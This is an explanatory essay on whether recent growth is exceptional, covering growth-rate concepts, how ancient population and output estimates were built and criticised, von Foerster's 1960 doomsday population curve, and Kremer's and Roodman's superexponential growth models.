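# Is recent progress exceptional? What long records of growth and technology can show

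## What it means to call recent progress exceptional

The long record of growth and technology consists of estimates, some good and many poor, of how many people lived in the past, how much they produced, what they invented and how well their machines worked. Estimates of population and of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, go back a million years or more, although for most of that span researchers derived the product estimates from the population estimates. Economists, historians and forecasters use the record to ask whether and how the present is unusual, and what is likely to come next.

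Popular claims about the pace of progress are hard to test because people rarely specify what they are measuring. In *Justin Trudeau's Davos address in full* (2018), the Canadian prime minister tells the World Economic Forum that the pace of change "has never been this fast" and "will never be this slow again", but he does not specify what is changing. He also combines a claim that today's rate is a record with a prediction that it will keep rising. People who call recent progress exceptional may mean either of these, or something much weaker. The table separates four claims, using "growth rate" to mean the proportional increase of a quantity per year.

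| Claim | Comparison that tests it | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The level is the highest ever | Latest value against the previous maximum | One series in constant units |
| The growth rate is the highest ever | Latest rate against all earlier rates, over windows of equal length | Past figures close enough together to give rates for short periods |
| Growth has accelerated (a lasting rise in the growth rate) | Average rate before and after a given date | A long stretch on both sides of the date |
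| One advance is a jump (a one-off departure above the earlier trend) | New value against the extrapolated trend | At least two earlier points, preferably many |

American incomes show how much these claims can differ. *The Facts of Economic Growth*, by the economist Charles Jones (2015), puts US gross domestic product (GDP) per person at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, nearly 17 times as much. Record levels are therefore routine, while the growth rate stayed close to 2% a year throughout. Which period grew fastest depends on how the data are divided. Growth averaged 2.50% a year in 1950–1973 and 2.55% in the six years 1995–2001, but only 1.72% in the six years after that. Short periods give more extreme averages than long ones, so a fair test compares periods of equal length. That is difficult for the distant past. Jones gives growth of 0.12% a year for Western Europe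 between 1000 and 1500, and a 500-year average can't show whether incomes grew ten times faster during one generation.

The burst of 1995–2001 is also a reason to reserve the word "acceleration" for a rise that lasts. A writer in 2000 could have called it an acceleration, but it ended within a few years.

Jumps need to be measured differently. AI Impacts, a research group that collected such cases and called them "discontinuities", converts each one into years of progress at the old rate, as described in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years on the old trend. Five years have passed, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts counts jumps of more than ten years as substantial and those of more than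 a hundred as large, and it starts a new trend only after two surprising points in a row. A jump can begin an acceleration or leave the later growth rate unchanged.

### Steady growth breaks records every year

A quantity that grows by a fixed percentage each year grows exponentially. Its doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the growth rate. In *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978), the physicist Al Bartlett gives a rule of thumb for this, which is to divide 70 by the percentage growth rate. A quantity therefore doubles in about 70 years at 1% a year and in about ten years at 7%. The same rule can be used to estimate a growth rate from a doubling time. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that gross world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, which implies growth of about 3.7% a year.

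An economy that starts at 100 and grows by exactly 3% every year reaches 200 after about 23 years, 400 after about 47 and 800 after about 70. Each doubling adds as much as the entire level before it, so the second adds 200 and the third adds 400. The yearly additions also grow, from 3 units in the first year to 56 in the hundredth. No year is exceptional, because the growth rate never changes, yet in any year people could truthfully say that output had never been so high and had never risen by so much. Trudeau's sentence, read as a remark about yearly additions, would also be true every year.

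The same is true of running totals. If the 3% growth had gone on for long enough, the latest 23 years would account for about half of everything the economy had ever produced, no matter which year the count ended. President Carter told Americans in 1977 that the world had used more oil in each of the 1950s and the 1960s than in all earlier history. Bartlett pointed out that this follows from growth of about 7% a year, which doubles consumption every ten years. Carter's comparison therefore shows that oil use had been growing fast for a long time, but not that anything had changed in the 1950s.

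An economy can reach a new high every year even while its percentage growth rate falls. If it adds 3 units a year, going from 100 to 103 to 106, its growth rate falls from 3% to 1.5% by the time it reaches 200. Economists call such growth additive. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares additive growth with constant percentage growth in data on total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and finds strong evidence for the additive pattern across countries and periods. If this is right, even a constant percentage growth rate in productivity would be a kind of speeding up, so anyone who says "faster" has to specify whether they mean units or percentages.

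On ordinary axes, exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then shoots up, and the take-off always seems to happen near the right-hand edge, wherever the chart ends. A logarithmic scale removes most of this illusion. Equal distances on it stand for equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 200 is as high as the step from 400 to 800. Exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, and acceleration bends the line upward. A jump that leaves the growth rate unchanged appears as a vertical step, with the same slope before and after.

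US income per person since 1870 is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the longer record for the West bends upward. In the figures that Jones takes from the economic historian Angus Maddison, Western income per person grew by 0.15% a year between 1500 and 1820, by 1.24% between 1820 and 1900, and by 1.94% between 1900 and 2006. The case for an acceleration at some point in the last few centuries is therefore much stronger than the case for one in the last few decades of Jones's data.

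If a growth rate rises once, from 1% to 3%, and stays there, growth is still exponential, only faster. Growth is superexponential if the rate keeps rising as the quantity gets larger. The usual formula makes the growth rate proportional to some power of the quantity. Suppose that the first doubling takes 20 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The doublings then take 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 years, and so on, and their total never passes 40 years. The formula gives an infinite value at year 40, a date known as a finite-time singularity. No real economy can follow such a formula to its end. The formula can still describe the past well, but it is hard to say when and how it stops applying.

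### Growth at the frontier and growth by copying

World totals combine frontier growth and catch-up growth. Frontier growth happens in the most productive economies and cannot come from copying others. Catch-up growth comes from adopting methods already in use elsewhere, and it can be very fast. *The New Kaldor Facts* (Jones and Romer, 2010) lists among the basic facts about growth that rates vary more among countries further from the technology frontier. Roodman cites Japan as a case where rapid catch-up growth proved temporary.

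World growth can accelerate even if the pace of invention stays the same. If half the world's output comes from frontier economies growing at 2%, and the other half from poorer economies whose growth rises from 2% to 6% as they install existing machinery, world growth doubles from 2% to 4% with no change at the frontier. Judging the speed of new technology therefore requires frontier data, although the world total can be used to judge how quickly the human economy as a whole is changing.

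It also matters whether one measures total output or output per person. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, by Roodman's figures, while output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. If output per person had grown at that average rate in both decades, growth in total output would have fallen by almost half, from about 4.6% a year to 2.4%.

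### Inside and outside views

A forecaster who has sorted out the four claims knows what has happened but not what to expect. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) divided the evidence for any forecast into two kinds. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as the manuscript a publisher is considering. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of earlier novels. The set of similar cases is the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within it is the base rate. Later writers say that a forecast takes an inside view if it reasons from the details of the case, and an outside view if it starts from the base rate.

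Kahneman and Tversky held that people rely far too much on information about the particular case, even when they have little of it, and especially when the case seems unique or they know it intimately. Nearly everyone is in that position when judging their own time, because they know its inventions in detail and those of the 1880s hardly at all.

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a remedy that weights both views. The forecaster picks a reference class (often the hardest step), estimates its average, makes an intuitive forecast, judges how reliable such forecasts are, and then moves the forecast towards the average accordingly. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books average 4,000. Given two manuscripts, the publisher can tell which will sell more 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Kahneman and Tversky convert the 80% into an index, 2 × 0.8 − 1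 = 0.6. An index of zero means the publisher does no better than chance, so the corrected forecast is the class average. An index of one means perfect foresight, so the intuitive forecast is left unchanged. With an index of 0.6, the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

A forecaster who follows this procedure will almost never predict an outcome beyond the range of past cases, though such outcomes do occur. This objection bears directly on claims about exceptional times. Kahneman and Tversky conceded it, but replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many ordinary ones. That reply is convincing for a publisher, who makes the same kind of forecast hundreds of times, but less so for the world economy, which has only one history and where overlooking a real acceleration might do far more harm than a false alarm.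 Kahneman and Tversky also allowed that some problems are "essentially unique", with little or no distributional evidence, and that nobody had yet evaluated their procedure systematically.

An outside view can also be less cautious than an inside view. In Roodman's sensible inside view of this century, population growth slows, poorer countries finish catching up, and world growth settles at 2.5% a year or less. He then fits a simple model to gross world product since 10,000 BCE, deliberately ignoring the particulars, and it projects an explosion in output. Neither forecast should be taken alone, because the first assumes that the steadiness of the last two centuries will continue and the second assumes that one rule has governed growth for twelve thousand years. In a comment on a fellow researcher's essay, Roodman advises against treating the two views as a strict dichotomy, since rival models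 of long-run growth could each be called the outside view.

### Two accelerations, or some other number

Most of the literature starts from the observation that world growth has accelerated markedly at least twice in about 10,000 years, once with farming and once with industry. In the population series that Jones cites, human numbers grew by about 0.00035% a year before farming, a rate that doubles the population every 200,000 years. Hanson (1998) estimates in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* that world product doubled about every 900 years during the farming era. World product now doubles about every 20 years.

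The number of past accelerations is uncertain. Mokyr (2018), an economic historian, describes the world economy as roughly stationary for some 97% of recorded history, with sustained growth only from the Industrial Revolution onwards. That suggests one acceleration, but it is compatible with an earlier one when farming began, thousands of years before written records. Hanson's count depends on how he combines growth curves. He needs three changes of pace in the last 10,000 years when he adds exponential curves together, but only two when he lets one curve blend gradually into the next. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) measures productivity growth in yearly increments instead of percentages, and finds that the increments became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

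Researchers disagree even more about what the accelerations mean. Jones and Romer treat accelerating growth over thousands of years as a fact for theory to explain, and on Roodman's preferred chart, with logarithmic scales on both axes, the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle undulations" along one rising line. If that is right, the puzzle is why frontier growth has been so steady since the nineteenth century, and a further acceleration would resume the older pattern. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, agrees that growth rose around the Industrial Revolution but finds almost no evidence that this rise continued an older trend. He judges that a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well, in which case forecasters have a couple of past events and no law connecting them. He also considers most of the premodern data extremely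 unreliable, and Roodman, who defends the smoother picture, does not claim that the data are good.

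## How estimates of ancient population and output were made

No country held a modern census before the late eighteenth century, and censuses did not become common until the nineteenth. All earlier figures for world population are therefore inferences, as are any output figures derived from them. Long-run studies also draw on the same few sources, so their estimates can agree and still be wrong.

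### Where the population figures come from

The oldest figures come from the ecologist Edward Deevey, whose 1960 population series in *Scientific American* starts in one million BCE. For 300,000 BCE he assumed an inhabited area of 85 million square kilometres and a density of 0.012 people per square kilometre, which gives about one million people. He put the population at 125,000 in one million BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE.

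Hanson (2000) called Deevey's numbers "forty year old speculations" and preferred newer ones, but these may be no better. One of the newer estimates is that half a million people were alive at some point between one million and 500,000 BCE. This figure seems to contain an arithmetic error. Roodman points out that the area and density used to calculate it multiply to 9.65 million, and Kenneth Weiss, who published the figure, readily assumed that he had made a mistake.

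The main source for population from 10,000 BCE to 1500 CE is the *Atlas of World Population History*, a 1978 Penguin paperback by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. The atlas gives populations for countries or regions at intervals of a century or half-century. Its twentieth-century figures mostly reproduce census counts, but evidence quickly becomes scarcer further back. For Burma, McEvedy and Jones cite a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, but their figures start in 400 BCE. They jokingly admitted that they had occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky.

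Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, works out how McEvedy and Jones filled the gaps in their atlas. Sometimes they started from the first census and worked backwards, which works well only with records of births, deaths and migration. For countries they knew nothing about, they used the growth rate of countries they thought similar. For dates before 1500, they often estimated how many people an economy of a given kind could support. They also wanted the world total to follow a smooth path. Their figure of 170 million for 1 CE is about 100 million below the accepted figure for 1000 CE, and they defended the low number by saying it fitted an "exponentially rising curve" better. So the first-millennium growth rate that later authors take from the atlas is partly an assumption.

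Later authors copied these numbers. The economist Michael Kremer, whose 1993 series many others use, took Deevey's figures for the period before 10,000 BCE and relied on McEvedy and Jones after that. Angus Maddison used studies of individual countries for 1500 onwards, but What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that he drew heavily on the atlas for all earlier dates. Guinnane finds that Maddison changed 23% of the atlas's country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. For example, he doubled its figure for Peru in 1000 and more than doubled its figure for the future United States in 1500.

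The HYDE database, the newest of the widely used series, supplies population and land-use figures to climate modellers. For premodern population it cites McEvedy and Jones, Maddison, and a third author who seems to have copied the French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben. Roodman finds no sign that HYDE adds new information. It mainly fills in the places and dates between existing estimates, and he warns that anyone who fits a growth curve to the filled-in values will mistake them for extra evidence.

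HYDE does at least give margins of error, which are ±1% from 2000 onward, ±5% in 1900, ±25% in 1700, ±75% in 1 CE and ±100% in 10,000 BCE, changing linearly between those dates. It does not give the probability that the true figure falls within them. Applying the ±75% margin to the atlas's estimate of 170 million people in 1 CE gives a range of 43 million to 298 million.

The published totals are similar, which some users find reassuring. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, wrote that his choice of authority made no difference, but that this doesn't mean the estimates are correct, "just that they are the same." McEvedy and Jones said they had tried to stay consistent with earlier totals. Caldwell and Schindlmayr (2002), in *Historical Population Estimates*, trace the accepted figures for growth after 1650 largely to one man, Walter Willcox, who particularly wanted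 to show that population grew in the seventeenth century because he saw this as evidence of the worldwide impact of European expansion.

### Income worked out from population

World output is population multiplied by income per person, so estimating output in 1000 CE requires figures for both. Maddison gave average world income per person for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and for several later dates, in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. He put bare subsistence at $400 a year. According to De Long, Maddison assumed that between 1500 and 1820 income per person did not grow in Asia and Africa, grew 0.1% a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and grew 0.2% a year in Western Europe.

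De Long used a different method, based on the Malthusian idea that population grows faster when people have more to live on. He compared Maddison's income estimates with world population growth from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War. Each extra percentage point of population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income per person. He then used this relationship to estimate income before 1820 from Kremer's population growth rates.

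De Long's results can be reproduced by hand. The fitted line gives an income of about $340 when population isn't growing. Roodman reconstructed the calculation and found that De Long averaged population growth over three neighbouring intervals. Around 1 CE the average is 0.055% a year, which adds $64 and gives an income of $404. For 1500 the three intervals run from 1400 to 1650. In Kremer's data, population doesn't grow between 1600 and 1650, which lowers De Long's estimate of income in 1500.

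Roodman also objects in principle that De Long takes a relationship from a period when the world was escaping Malthusian limits and applies it to one when those limits still held. But Roodman's own method is no less indirect. He starts from Maddison's figures, updated for Western Europe, and fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. The table compares the three sets of figures, using the version of De Long's that leaves out a separate adjustment for new kinds of goods.

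| Year | Maddison | De Long | Roodman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | $467 | $404 | $467 |
| 1000 | $453 | $494 | $453 |
| 1300 | none | $331 | $551 |
| 1400 | none | $476 | $541 |
| 1500 | $566 | $512 | $625 |

In Maddison's figures, income per person falls by 3% in the first millennium and rises by 25% over the next five centuries. In De Long's, it rises by 22% and then by only 4%. Estimates differ even more for the fourteenth century, when the Black Death struck. Income per person rises by 44% in De Long's figures and falls by 2% in Roodman's, although Roodman acknowledges that historians think European incomes rose after the plague.

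These methods are circular. De Long infers income from the growth of population, Roodman infers it from the level of population, and McEvedy and Jones often inferred population from their idea of the economy. A researcher who uses the resulting output series to ask whether larger economies grow faster is partly testing the assumptions used to build it. Hanson's partial defence is that if income per person stayed near subsistence until about 1500, reasonable population figures are enough for reasonable output figures. That would make errors in estimates of ancient income fairly harmless, but it would also mean that the output series contains almost no information beyond the population series.

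The adjustment for new goods makes a larger difference to total growth than any of these disputes. De Long estimated that three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on things that did not exist in 1800, and he "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied income growth since 1800 by four. This raises estimated world output in 2000 from about 560 times its level in 1 CE to about 2,200 times. Roodman rejects the adjustment because goods also improved between 800 and 1800, by an amount nobody has measured.

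Both income series remain in use. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* builds on De Long's figures, which it describes as plausible but does not analyse in depth. When the research organisation Equitable Growth reprinted De Long's paper in 2014, he wrote that his thinking had changed and that it was time for an update. The statistics website Our World in Data still lists Maddison's 2010 database among the sources for its world output series, which it last updated in July 2026.

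### Guinnane's case against the country figures

Economists have used the atlas mainly to compare countries, for example to test whether a particular event or crop made populations grow. Guinnane examined the book, a digital version of its figures, and every article citing it in the five leading economics journals up to 2020.

Many of the growth rates are suspiciously neat. In 35% of the countries, population exactly doubles between 1 and 1000 CE. Austria gains 250,000 people in every half-century from 1650 to 1800. Afghanistan has half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800. Guinnane calls such cases "soft clones" because they look like separate observations but contain the information of only one.

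Economists created further clones by splitting the atlas's regions into countries, each of which necessarily has its region's growth rate. The atlas divides Africa into only 12 regions, but a 2011 study by Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian has 47 African countries, most of them made this way. Guinnane tested the practice on American states, whose populations he knew. The median error was 20% when he estimated each state's 1900 population from its 1970 share of its region's population, and 44% when he assumed equal density within each region.

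Authors often reply that random errors do little harm. This is true if population is the outcome under study and the errors are classical, meaning that each one is added to the true value and is unrelated to it. Such errors make the results less precise but don't bias them. If population is instead one of the explanations, classical errors shrink its estimated effect towards zero and bias the estimates for the other explanations in directions that are hard to predict.

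The errors in the atlas are not classical, because its rounding depends on population size. McEvedy and Jones rounded populations below one million to the nearest 100,000, those between one and ten million to the nearest 250,000, and so on up to the nearest 5 million for populations above 100 million. Larger countries can therefore have larger errors. Guinnane simulated the rounding errors a thousand times, for several years and under several assumptions about their distribution. He found a statistically significant correlation between the error and the true population in 72% to 94% of the runs. Rounding can also distort growth rates. According to the atlas, Portugal's population rose by 39% in the fifteenth century, but from rounding alone the true increase could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

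Nunn and Qian found that the arrival of the potato raised population in the Old World. When Guinnane left out the African clones, the estimated effect fell only slightly, from 0.0325 to 0.0296, but its margin of error grew enough to make the effect statistically insignificant. When he left out the clones on every continent, the effect was larger and significant again. These results don't refute the potato theory, but they show how much the precision of the original estimate depended on observations that weren't real.

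Guinnane concludes that econometric results based on the atlas are unreliable, and that researchers who insist on using it should at least analyse the regions it reports and discard the clones. He does not object to studies that use only its figures for 1900 and later. Historians have produced better estimates for many countries since 1978, so he does not think the distant past is unknowable. Part of his complaint is that economists have no incentive to use these estimates or to pay for more.

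Some of this criticism does not apply to world totals. Rounding to the nearest 5 million changes a total of 265 million by at most 1%, and measuring world growth does not require dividing the world into clones. But adding countries together does not remove errors they share, such as those from assuming a particular growth rate or a smooth population curve.

### Growth in the first millennium, calculated several ways

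The period from 1 to 1000 CE is a good test of how much these choices matter. The U.S. Census Bureau has collected the main published estimates of world population. The annual growth rate is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later estimate to the earlier one, divided by 999 years.

| Estimate | 1 CE (millions) | 1000 CE (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones | 170 | 265 | 0.044% |
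| Biraben | 255 | 254 | 0.000% |
| Durand, low figures | 270 | 275 | 0.002% |
| Durand, high figures | 330 | 345 | 0.004% |
| United Nations (1999) | 300 | 310 | 0.003% |
| Lowest start, highest end | 170 | 345 | 0.071% |
| Highest start, lowest end | 400 | 254 | −0.045% |

The atlas, which Kremer, De Long and Roodman used, gives a population growth rate about ten times as high as any of the other authors' figures. By the other estimates, the world had hardly more people in 1000 than a thousand years earlier. If the estimates for the two dates come from different authors, it is uncertain whether the population grew or shrank.

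These estimates agree much better for 1000 to 1500, with population growth of 0.09% to 0.12% a year. In McEvedy and Jones's figures, the growth rate roughly doubled between the two periods, which looks like part of a gradual acceleration, while in Biraben's it rose from zero to 0.12%, which looks more like a sudden start. They disagree almost entirely because of their figures for 1 CE, and McEvedy and Jones chose theirs partly because it made the curve smoother.

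### What archaeology can add

Archaeologists can use radiocarbon dates to study ancient population without relying on estimates of the world total. Charcoal, seeds and bones contain radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after the organism dies, so a laboratory can estimate their age. Researchers collect hundreds or thousands of these dates from one region and count how many fall in each period, assuming that more people leave more remains. The resulting curve can show a population boom or collapse in centuries for which the atlas's figures are only guesses.

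Such a curve shows relative changes, not numbers of people. Older remains have had more time to decay, which makes early populations look too small and later growth too fast unless researchers correct for it. Converting radiocarbon ages to calendar dates can create false peaks, and dates are plentiful only where archaeologists have dug a lot. Counts of houses or measurements of settlements can give actual numbers, but only if researchers assume how many people lived in each house. These methods work best for single regions, and Garfinkel uses regional data to test the long-run growth pattern. Guinnane suggests that archaeological work might be the way to improve a figure such as the population of Poland in 1400.

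Genetic evidence reaches further back but doesn't measure total population. A study of human DNA that Hanson relied on points to a population bottleneck about two million years ago. Roodman notes that this bottleneck was among the ancestors of people alive today, and that there may have been many other humans at the time.

### Which conclusions survive the errors

Very large differences in growth would remain after correcting almost any plausible mistake, because an error at either end of a long period has little effect on the average annual rate. If Deevey's population for one million BCE is ten times too high, and 10 million people were alive in 10,000 BCE instead of the usual estimate of 4 million, growth before farming averaged 0.0007% a year instead of 0.00035%. The Census Bureau's full range of estimates gives 0.03% to 0.06% a year for the next ten thousand years, which is still at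 least forty times as fast.

The modern rise is just as secure. Even with the highest figure for 1900 and the lowest for 1950, growth works out at 0.6% a year, more than eight times the fastest rate in the table for the first millennium.

The timing of changes before about 1500 is much less certain. Biraben has world population falling by a fifth between 200 and 400 CE, while McEvedy and Jones's atlas has it level at 190 million. Estimates differ even for seventeenth-century England, one of the best-documented cases anywhere. The atlas has the population of England and Wales growing by 0.26% a year between 1650 and 1700, then by 0.10% a year over the next 50 years. The historians Wrigley and Schofield, who later reconstructed births and deaths, found a decline of 0.07% a year in the first period and growth of 0.26% a year in the second. The atlas therefore shows growth slowing just before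 the Industrial Revolution, when the better evidence shows it recovering.

It is even harder to judge whether growth sped up smoothly. Roodman tested his growth model by lowering all the output figures by an amount based on HYDE's margin for each date, then raising them, and the results hardly changed. But a smooth series stays smooth when every early figure moves in the same direction, so this test can't show what would happen if the figures for some centuries were too high and others too low, or if the real path had collapses and bursts of growth that McEvedy and Jones smoothed away.

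## One accelerating curve through all of history

If the smooth rise in the published figures is real, one formula may describe all of it, without separate agricultural and industrial revolutions. The usual formula is growth rate = s × y^B, where y is population or output, s is a constant that sets the overall pace, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever y doubles. If B is 0.55, it rises by 46% with each doubling of y. If B is zero, size doesn't affect the growth rate, so growth is exponential. If B is −1, growth is additive, meaning that y increases by the same amount in each period.

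Any B above zero produces a finite-time singularity, and the date is easy to work out by following y^(−B) instead of y. When B is 1, this is just 1/y. It falls each year by B × y^(−B) times the growth rate, and since the growth rate is s × y^B, the yearly fall is always B × s. So y^(−B) falls in a straight line from its present value y₀^(−B) and reaches zero, where y is infinite, after y₀^(−B) / (B × s) years. Today's growth rate is s × y₀^B, which gives a simple rule:

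time left = 1 / (B × today's growth rate)

With B = 1 and growth of 2% a year, the time left is 1/0.02, or 50 years. With B = 0.55 and growth of 3%, it is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. The rule leaves out random shocks and depreciation.

It also gives an early test of any such forecast. An economy growing at 3% and 61 years from the singularity should be growing at 3.6% ten years later. If it is still growing at 3%, the singularity is still 61 years away, ten years later than first forecast.

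### A population forecast for 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students, Mora and Amiot, fitted this formula to world population in *Doomsday* (1960). They collected 24 published estimates and found B close to 1. The estimates run from year 0 to 1958, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* They put the singularity at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. That date is in mid-November 2026, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November.

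The date was partly a joke, but the argument behind it was serious. Fruit flies in a jar compete for food, so crowding slows their population growth. Von Foerster and his students thought people were different because they can cooperate and invent, so a larger population is better at overcoming the limits on its growth. They did not expect the population to become infinite, and they proposed halving the world's birth rate.

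Their curve held up well for about thirty years. In the 1970s and 1980s it was closer to the actual figures than many demographers' projections were, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). The historian Alan MacEachern says that it started to become less accurate around 1993, and Willms says that population was still slightly ahead of the curve in 1994.

Growth rates would have revealed the problem sooner. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates a world population of two billion to 1927, four billion to 1974 and five billion to 1987. Population grew by about 1.5% a year between 1927 and 1974, slightly faster than the 1.4% needed to match the curve. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by 1.7% a year, when matching the curve required 2.2%. Because population had earlier grown faster than the curve, this shortfall in growth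 did not show in the population totals for years. World population growth had peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, three years after the forecast appeared, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026).

The curve implied a world population of more than 25 billion by 2020. On 13 November 2026, the actual population was about 8.3 billion and growing by roughly 0.9% a year.

Demographers call the cause the demographic transition, a shift from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, so population surges until birth rates fall too. The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that the forecast was wrong about where population growth came from. Population grew because more children survived, not because people were having many more of them, and death rates can only fall so far. The average number of children per woman worldwide dropped from 4.97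 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–2020, according to the United Nations figures that Roodman cites. It is now about 2.2, according to a demographer quoted in Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*. The UN expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

Roodman also cites an explanation from the economist Oded Galor. Technology had earlier allowed the population to grow, but Galor argues that as it made production more complex, schooling became more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each.

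The curve would have failed even if births had not fallen. By late 2016, with ten years left, it required the population to grow by 10% a year, which is faster than humans can reproduce.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his students said little about how cooperation speeds up growth. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) supplied an economic mechanism with two parts. The first is that more people have more ideas. Ideas are "nonrival", meaning any number of people can use the same one at once. Only one farmer at a time can use a plough, but everyone can use its design. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast.

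The other part comes from Malthus. When technology improves, people have more to eat, and their numbers grow until income per person is back at subsistence. Because land is fixed, each extra person adds a little less output. Suppose 1% more people produce only two-thirds of a per cent more output. Each 1% improvement in technology then supports about 3% more people, so population grows three times as fast as technology. Since the growth rate of technology is proportional to the size of the population, the growth rate of population is too, which is the formula with B = 1.

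Kremer tested this by regressing the growth rate of world population in each period on the population at the start of that period. According to Roodman, Kremer estimated B at 1.03 on the full series, and at 1.22 (standard error 0.11) on the data up to 1960, before births fell. Both estimates are close to what the theory predicts.

The data fit the curve less closely than those estimates suggest. The table uses Kremer's figures for the period before 1500, as listed in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999), then De Long's up to 1998 and Popular Science's for 2026. If B is 1, 1/y should fall by the same amount every year. The last column gives that amount as the growth rate per billion people, so it should be the same in every row.

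| Period | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per year for each billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 0.004% | 1.0% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 to 50 | 0.06% | 4.5% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 1.4% |
| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 0.3% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% | 0.4% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.51% | 0.6% |
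| 1850–1950 | 1,200 to 2,500 | 0.73% | 0.4% |
| 1950–1998 | 2,500 to 6,000 | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 1998–2026 | 6,000 to 8,300 | 1.2% | 0.2% |

The formula fits the period from 1 CE to 1998 fairly well. The growth rate rose about fortyfold, while the last column stayed between 0.2% and 0.6%. The formula fits early farmers badly, because their population grew about ten times as fast as the later pattern would imply for its size. Lowering B from 1 to 0.55 helps somewhat, reducing the ratio of the highest to the lowest value in the last column from about 27 to about ten. The ancient figures are poor enough that some of the remaining variation could be error.

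A deeper problem with a single world series is that growth and population both rose over time, so anything else that rose, such as trade or literacy, would also appear to explain the growth. Kremer therefore looked for populations that had developed separately. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut the land routes between several parts of the world. Africa, Europe and Asia together had the most people, followed by the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland. If more people have more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the regions with more people.

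By the time European ships reconnected these places, their levels of technology ranked in the predicted order. The Old World had the most advanced technology, the Americas had cities and farming, the Australians were hunter-gatherers, the Tasmanians had a simpler toolkit than the mainlanders, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If the order of the five regions had been random, the chance of it matching the prediction exactly would have been 1 in 120.

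This is better evidence than the world series because it doesn't depend on estimates of growth in particular centuries. But the places with the most people were also the largest, and a larger land mass has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. With only five cases, we can't separate the effect of more inventors from the effect of more species to domesticate.

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested the Malthusian half of the theory by comparing preindustrial countries that differed in land quality and in how early they took up farming. Places with better land or an earlier start had denser populations but not significantly higher incomes, as Malthus would have expected. However, the density figures come from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, so Guinnane's criticisms apply here too.

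### Growth with random shocks

Kremer's regression treats chance as an error added separately to each period. Real shocks have lasting effects. A plague that kills a third of the population also removes future inventors, so under this theory it slows growth for generations, and a lucky invention speeds it up for just as long. Roodman built a model of world output in which shocks compound in this way. In the notation of random processes it is

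dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first bracket is the steady part of growth, made up of the superexponential term and a constant rate δ, which is negative if knowledge and equipment wear out. The last term adds a random shock at every instant, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Roodman uses the square root because it makes the equation solvable, and he concedes that it may misstate how random history was. In his tests on simulated histories, his method's estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for a regression like Kremer's.

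Roodman then fitted the model to several versions of the output record. "Explosion" here means that output becomes infinite. Half of the model's possible futures explode by the median date.

| Data | B | Median explosion |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
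| Preferred data, early output lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred data, early output raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred data, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's output figures, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

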